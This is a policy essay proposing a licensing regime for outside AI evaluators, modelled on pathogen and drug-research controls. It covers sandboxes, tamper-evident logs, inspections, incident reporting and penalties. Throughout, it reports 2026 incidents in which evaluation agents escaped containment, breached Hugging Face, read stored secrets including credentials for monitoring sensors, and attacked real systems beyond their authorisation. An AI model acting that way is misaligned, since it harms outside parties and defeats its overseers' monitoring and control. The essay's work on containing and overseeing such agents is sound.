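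An AI agent can also act by itself. Bacteria can escape through a torn glove, but an agent can search for weaknesses in its containment. A laboratory can keep using a validated method of killing anthrax, whereas a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's. Hurel and colleagues concentrate on people who misuse access or make mistakes, and deliberately leave out most model misbehaviour. They published in May 2026, two months before agents caused the summer's worst incidents. A licence based on their controls would therefore need substantial additions.

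Models also go out of date, whereas plague will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. The most useful time to test a model may be the three weeks before its release, so a delay that would only annoy a vaccine researcher could make an evaluator's test pointless.

### Who issues the licence and who needs one

California has gone furthest towards an official system. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models and a state registry of auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). A state agency must certify the first of these organisations by January 2028 (Stan, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). The registry will follow by January 2029, and after that only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers.

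Those audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), so registration doesn't seem to entitle anyone to a helpful-only model. But California will have an agency with experience of deciding who is competent to examine an AI company.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) suggest that national bodies such as AI safety institutes could accredit outside evaluators. These institutes have the expertise, but they also test models themselves, which would give them a conflict of interest. The American pathogen programme has the same problem, because the agencies that run it also operate laboratories it regulates. If AISI had been the licensing body in July 2026, it would have had to decide whether to suspend itself. A separate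 office that borrows AISI's experts would be better.

The pathogen rules apply to government laboratories as well as universities. An AI licence should likewise cover developers, at least when they run agents with reduced safeguards. A licence that covered only outsiders would not have applied to the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

A licence also doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will get the model. Scientists with permission to study cannabis depended on one grower for decades, and a closed model will only ever have one supplier, its developer. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluations are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline. They also warn that a badly written legal requirement could shift the balance too far towards evaluators and compromise the model's security. A reasonable rule might require developers to give licensed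 evaluators hosted access or explain the refusal to the licensing body.

The developer should also have to identify the model it supplies. One batch of research cannabis was much weaker than labelled, and an evaluator could similarly receive a model that differs from the one on sale. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let evaluators refer to it precisely without learning how the developer built it. For a helpful-only version, the developer should also report how often it still refuses and how its scores on harmless tests compare with the public model's.

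### Checks on organisations and people

Hurel and colleagues recommend screening an evaluator's staff and assessing its security before giving it access. Experience with controlling access to pathogens supports a basic background check, but the anthrax letters are a reason not to trust everyone who passes.

Individual approval would have been more useful in the Mythos leak. A background check might have cleared the contractor's employee, who then let unapproved colleagues use the model. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, small physical devices that a user needs to log in. Giving one to each approved person would make access harder to share, though an approved person could still type in a friend's questions.

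Personal checks would not have prevented the containment failures, since the staff weren't trying to attack anyone. A check on the organisation might have, if it had included the test environment. Irregular is a specialist security firm and would probably have done well on a questionnaire, but an assessor who tried to reach the internet from inside its sandbox would have been much more likely to find the open connection.

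### An approved test plan

Drug researchers need approval for a particular project, and an evaluator could likewise submit a project plan for approval. The plan would name the model, the subject, the staff, the tools, any network connections and the end date. The licensing body could then set conditions that suit the work, rather than impose the same ones on a conversation about fraud as on an unsupervised hacking test.

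An outside reviewer might have asked AISI why its agents needed the open internet. But the reviewer could have made AISI's mistake of relying on a judgment about earlier models. Approval should therefore lapse when an evaluator switches to a more capable model, even if nothing else in the plan changes.

A plan would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI already intended its agents to stay off the internet.

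The older systems also required approval for every change, and pathogen laboratories could wait months for an amendment. If an evaluator had to wait that long, the model might already be on sale. One solution would be to reserve a tenth of the evaluator's time for unexpected findings. In that time the evaluator could investigate anything without further approval, using the approved tools and staying within the approved network limits, and report it afterwards.

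### Premises and hosted access

The developer should normally host the model. Dangerous answers may also justify having evaluators work in a supervised room. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as "preferred but currently unfeasible", but METR staff now work inside Anthropic, so it is feasible for at least some evaluators. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use, such as escorts, on-site reading rooms and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. A supervised room makes answers harder to photograph, but evaluators could still remember them.

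American inspectors approved two of the highest-security pathogen laboratories despite weak perimeters, so the licensing body should test barriers rather than accept a description of them. The barriers that matter for an agent are digital. Anthropic now tells evaluators that, by default, a sandbox's only outside connection should be to the model. Evaluators should also keep the access keys for that connection outside the sandbox, where an agent can't take them.

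If everyone had followed these rules, Anthropic's four incidents probably wouldn't have happened. AISI's agents would have had no internet access unless the institute obtained an exception. A strict version of the rules might even have prevented the breach at Hugging Face, because it would have disconnected the store of software packages through which OpenAI's agents escaped. But agents under these rules can't download tools they turn out to need, so testers have to install everything in advance.

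### Logs, and who may read them

Server logs are better evidence than a drug researcher's stock book because the evaluator doesn't write them. But an agent may be able to interfere with them. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents also read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, according to Axios. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

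A licence could require a log that reveals later changes. Let eₜ be the entry at step t, and let H be a standard function that turns any data into a short fingerprint. The server calculates

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, eₜ).

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the server regularly sends the latest fingerprint to the licensing body, nobody can rewrite earlier entries without being detected. This doesn't help if an entry was false when the server recorded it, so the server should record the agent's commands from outside the sandbox.

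A person also has to read the logs. Anthropic at first missed its fourth incident because it had relied on an AI agent, partly for speed, to find the relevant runs.

Anyone who reads the logs also sees the evaluator's secret test questions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. Its creators ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set, because any questions they used had to pass through OpenAI's servers.

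Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official test and reduced pollution while it was running. An AI developer wouldn't need such software to do something similar, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the model throughout.

Some developers promise not to retain an evaluator's data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. They consider three remedies:

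- **A trusted intermediary** could see the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control.
- **Cryptography** might one day prove that a developer isn't logging an evaluator's questions. Researchers have used related methods for AI audits, but mainly to protect the developer's model.
- **Secure hardware** can process data in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read. One demonstration protected both sides, but it handled only standard question sets and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

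For now, the licensing body could act as the intermediary. It would hold the full logs, while the developer would see only the number of queries, their times and any automatic alerts. The developer's computers would still have to process the queries, so a dishonest developer could secretly copy them. Inspections and penalties would have to deter that until the hardware improves.

Hiding test details from the developer also has a drawback. After an early evaluation by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Evaluators should therefore be free to show the developer their questions when they think the developer's help is worth the risk.

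### Inspections that test the sandbox

The pathogen programme's unannounced visits are worth copying, but critics have faulted its inspectors for counting vials while neglecting dangerous procedures. Inspectors of AI evaluators would make a similar mistake if they checked that everyone had signed a confidentiality agreement but never tested the sandbox.

An inspector could give an agent a harmless task, such as contacting a marked server outside the sandbox. The sandbox should block the attempt, and the monitor should alert a person. This test would probably have exposed the open connection at Irregular and the lack of a dedicated monitor for AISI's evaluation. It could easily have missed the unknown flaw in OpenAI's software, unless the inspector used an agent as capable as those that found it.

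Serious inspection can be expensive. Stan reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one of the attackers. Neither fact shows that METR's findings were wrong, but an inspector shouldn't need free credits from the company it is investigating. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and the licensing body could decide how to spend it.

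### Incident reports

Pathogen laboratories must report releases immediately, including small ones that hurt nobody. A similar rule for AI should cover near misses, such as the alert at OpenAI in June, before its agents reached Hugging Face. An outside body told of that alert might have stopped the evaluation, or at least asked why it was continuing.

Faster reporting might also have helped AISI. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24, told Irregular and the affected companies on July 27, and told the public on July 30. AISI's agents began their unauthorised activity on July 25. If Anthropic had had to report within 24 hours, and the licensing body had immediately warned every licence holder, AISI could have learned that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems at about the time its own agents began to do unauthorised things. AISI might still have continued, since OpenAI had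 publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21 and AISI's tests still went ahead with internet access.

People have to feel safe making these reports. Many scientists thought the prosecution of Thomas Butler would discourage colleagues from reporting missing plague samples. Hurel and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith research. Anthropic calls its own approach a "blameless postmortem", a review that looks for causes rather than someone to blame. A licence could promise that an honest, prompt report won't by itself lead to a penalty.

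Evaluators need a different procedure for discoveries about what a model can do. Hurel and colleagues propose that evaluators tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours of finding it. The licensing body should receive the same report, since the developer may have a launch planned for that week.

### Penalties and appeals

When a developer hosts the model, it can suspend an evaluator's access within minutes, before any investigation, and restore it the next day if the alarm was false. But a company could use the same power to silence a critical evaluator just before a release. A licence might therefore let the developer suspend access for two days on security grounds, after which the licensing body would have to confirm or reverse the decision.

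The drug rules are a useful precedent for appeals because they require the government to give reasons and offer the applicant a hearing. The procedure would have to be much faster for AI, perhaps taking five working days. The licensing criteria should also be public. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised the White House for keeping its updated framework for voluntary AI testing secret, and argued that the secrecy is contrary to the rule of law. The licensing body may have to keep test questions confidential, but applicants can't properly challenge a refusal without knowing the standard they failed to meet.

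The heaviest penalties, including prosecution, should be for deliberate misuse and for hiding an accident. Harsher punishment would probably not have prevented any of the 2026 containment failures, because the people running the tests didn't know what their agents would do. It might have deterred the person who shared access to Mythos.

### Two small evaluators

Suppose two firms with five employees each apply for a licence. One wants a helpful-only model for four weeks to act as the attacker in tests of banks' chatbots, to see whether a fraudster could talk them into revealing customers' details. The other wants to find out what an unreleased model knows about dangerous pathogens, so it needs the helpful-only version as its target. Suitable terms might look like this:

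| Condition | Fraud testers (attacker) | Biology testers (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for access | Other attackers have proved too weak | The model itself is under test |
| Classifiers | Biology and cyber filters on | Biology filters off, cyber filters on |
| Place of work | Their own office, with hardware keys | A supervised room |
| Staff checks | Identity, criminal record and conflicts of interest | The same, plus a suitability review |
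| Tools | Text messages to the approved chatbots only | Text only, unless the plan justifies more |
| What they may take away | Attack prompts and transcripts, under security rules | Scores and approved extracts |
| Approval of each plan | Automatic after two working days without an objection | Explicit, after expert review |

The fraud testers should first have to show that neither an open-weight model with its refusals removed nor an ordinary model that cooperates would be enough for their tests. The biology testers have no substitute, but a leak of their results could do more lasting harm, so their licence terms are stricter.

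Monitoring also works much better for the fraud testers. Suppose that one evaluator in 1,000 would use the model to seek help with a biological weapon, and that an automatic monitor looks for such requests. When it raises an alert, the odds that the evaluator is misusing the model become

odds after alert = odds before × P(alert if misuse) / P(alert if honest).

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of testers in each field are misusers, and that the monitor catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest fraud testers. An alert on a fraud tester then raises the probability of misuse from 0.1% to about 47%, which is enough to justify a pause and a phone call. But honest biology testers ask about pathogens all day, so the monitor would flag nearly all of them, and an alert would leave the probability at about 0.1%. Biology testers therefore need a supervised room and a reviewer who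 can recognise a question that doesn't belong in the plan.

A dishonest employee among the fraud testers could also use the model to write scams, which would look much like legitimate work in the log. The licence should therefore restrict where the model's messages can go. If the system delivers them straight to the approved chatbots, an employee would have to copy them out by hand to use them on real people. A limit on the number of messages would help too.

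The fraud testers also have a privacy problem if they borrow one developer's model to attack a chatbot that runs on a competitor's, because the lending developer's logs will contain every working attack on the competitor's model. The licensing body should hold those logs, and the evaluator should report the weaknesses to the bank and the competitor first.

### Objections to licensing

A licence could favour large organisations because many of its costs are fixed. Suppose security, paperwork and staff checks cost $200,000 a year. A firm with a budget of $1 million would spend 20% on compliance, while one with $20 million would spend 1%. The cost would multiply if every state and country had its own licence. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's laws partly because they could further fragment regulation.

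Lighter terms for lower-risk work would help, as would shared secure rooms and recognition of other countries' licences. The current system also favours organisations with money and contacts. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, notes that researchers need accounts to test AI systems and that companies can restrict those accounts. A licence with public criteria would at least give newcomers something to apply for. Tlaie and Farrell say that waiting for a mature industry of evaluators could let poor practices become established, and they recommend starting with the most advanced or highest-stakes systems.

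The history of drug research makes the objection about delay harder to answer. Outside evaluators had about a week to test some Claude models, so even the 38 days in the old drug rule would be far too long. If organisations and their staff were licensed in advance, only the individual plan would need approval. The fraud testers could then start after two days if nobody objected.

No reply from the AI licensing body would have to count as real permission, though. When a drug researcher tried the new notice procedure under the HALT Fentanyl Act, nobody replied. The body should therefore issue a receipt automatically, and developers should have to accept it as permission. Approving the biology testers automatically would be too risky, so the body would need enough expert reviewers to answer them within days. If it couldn't hire enough reviewers, licensing could easily make pre-release testing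 worse.

A licence could also make people feel safer than they are. The public might take a licensed evaluator's report as a government guarantee, or a developer might cut its own testing because outsiders had done some. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, writes that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety work. AISI would surely have qualified for any sensible licence in July 2026, but its agents still attacked real people's systems.

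Public reports could reduce this danger by stating which model version an evaluator tested, for how long and under what limits. The licensing body could also publish every accident and near miss, along with the number of licensed tests. Hurel and colleagues call their risk ratings indicative because the ratings rest largely on expert judgment. They want to improve the ratings with data from real evaluations. A licensing system could collect that data, including how often vetted evaluators have leaks or accidents, which nobody can yet estimate with confidence.
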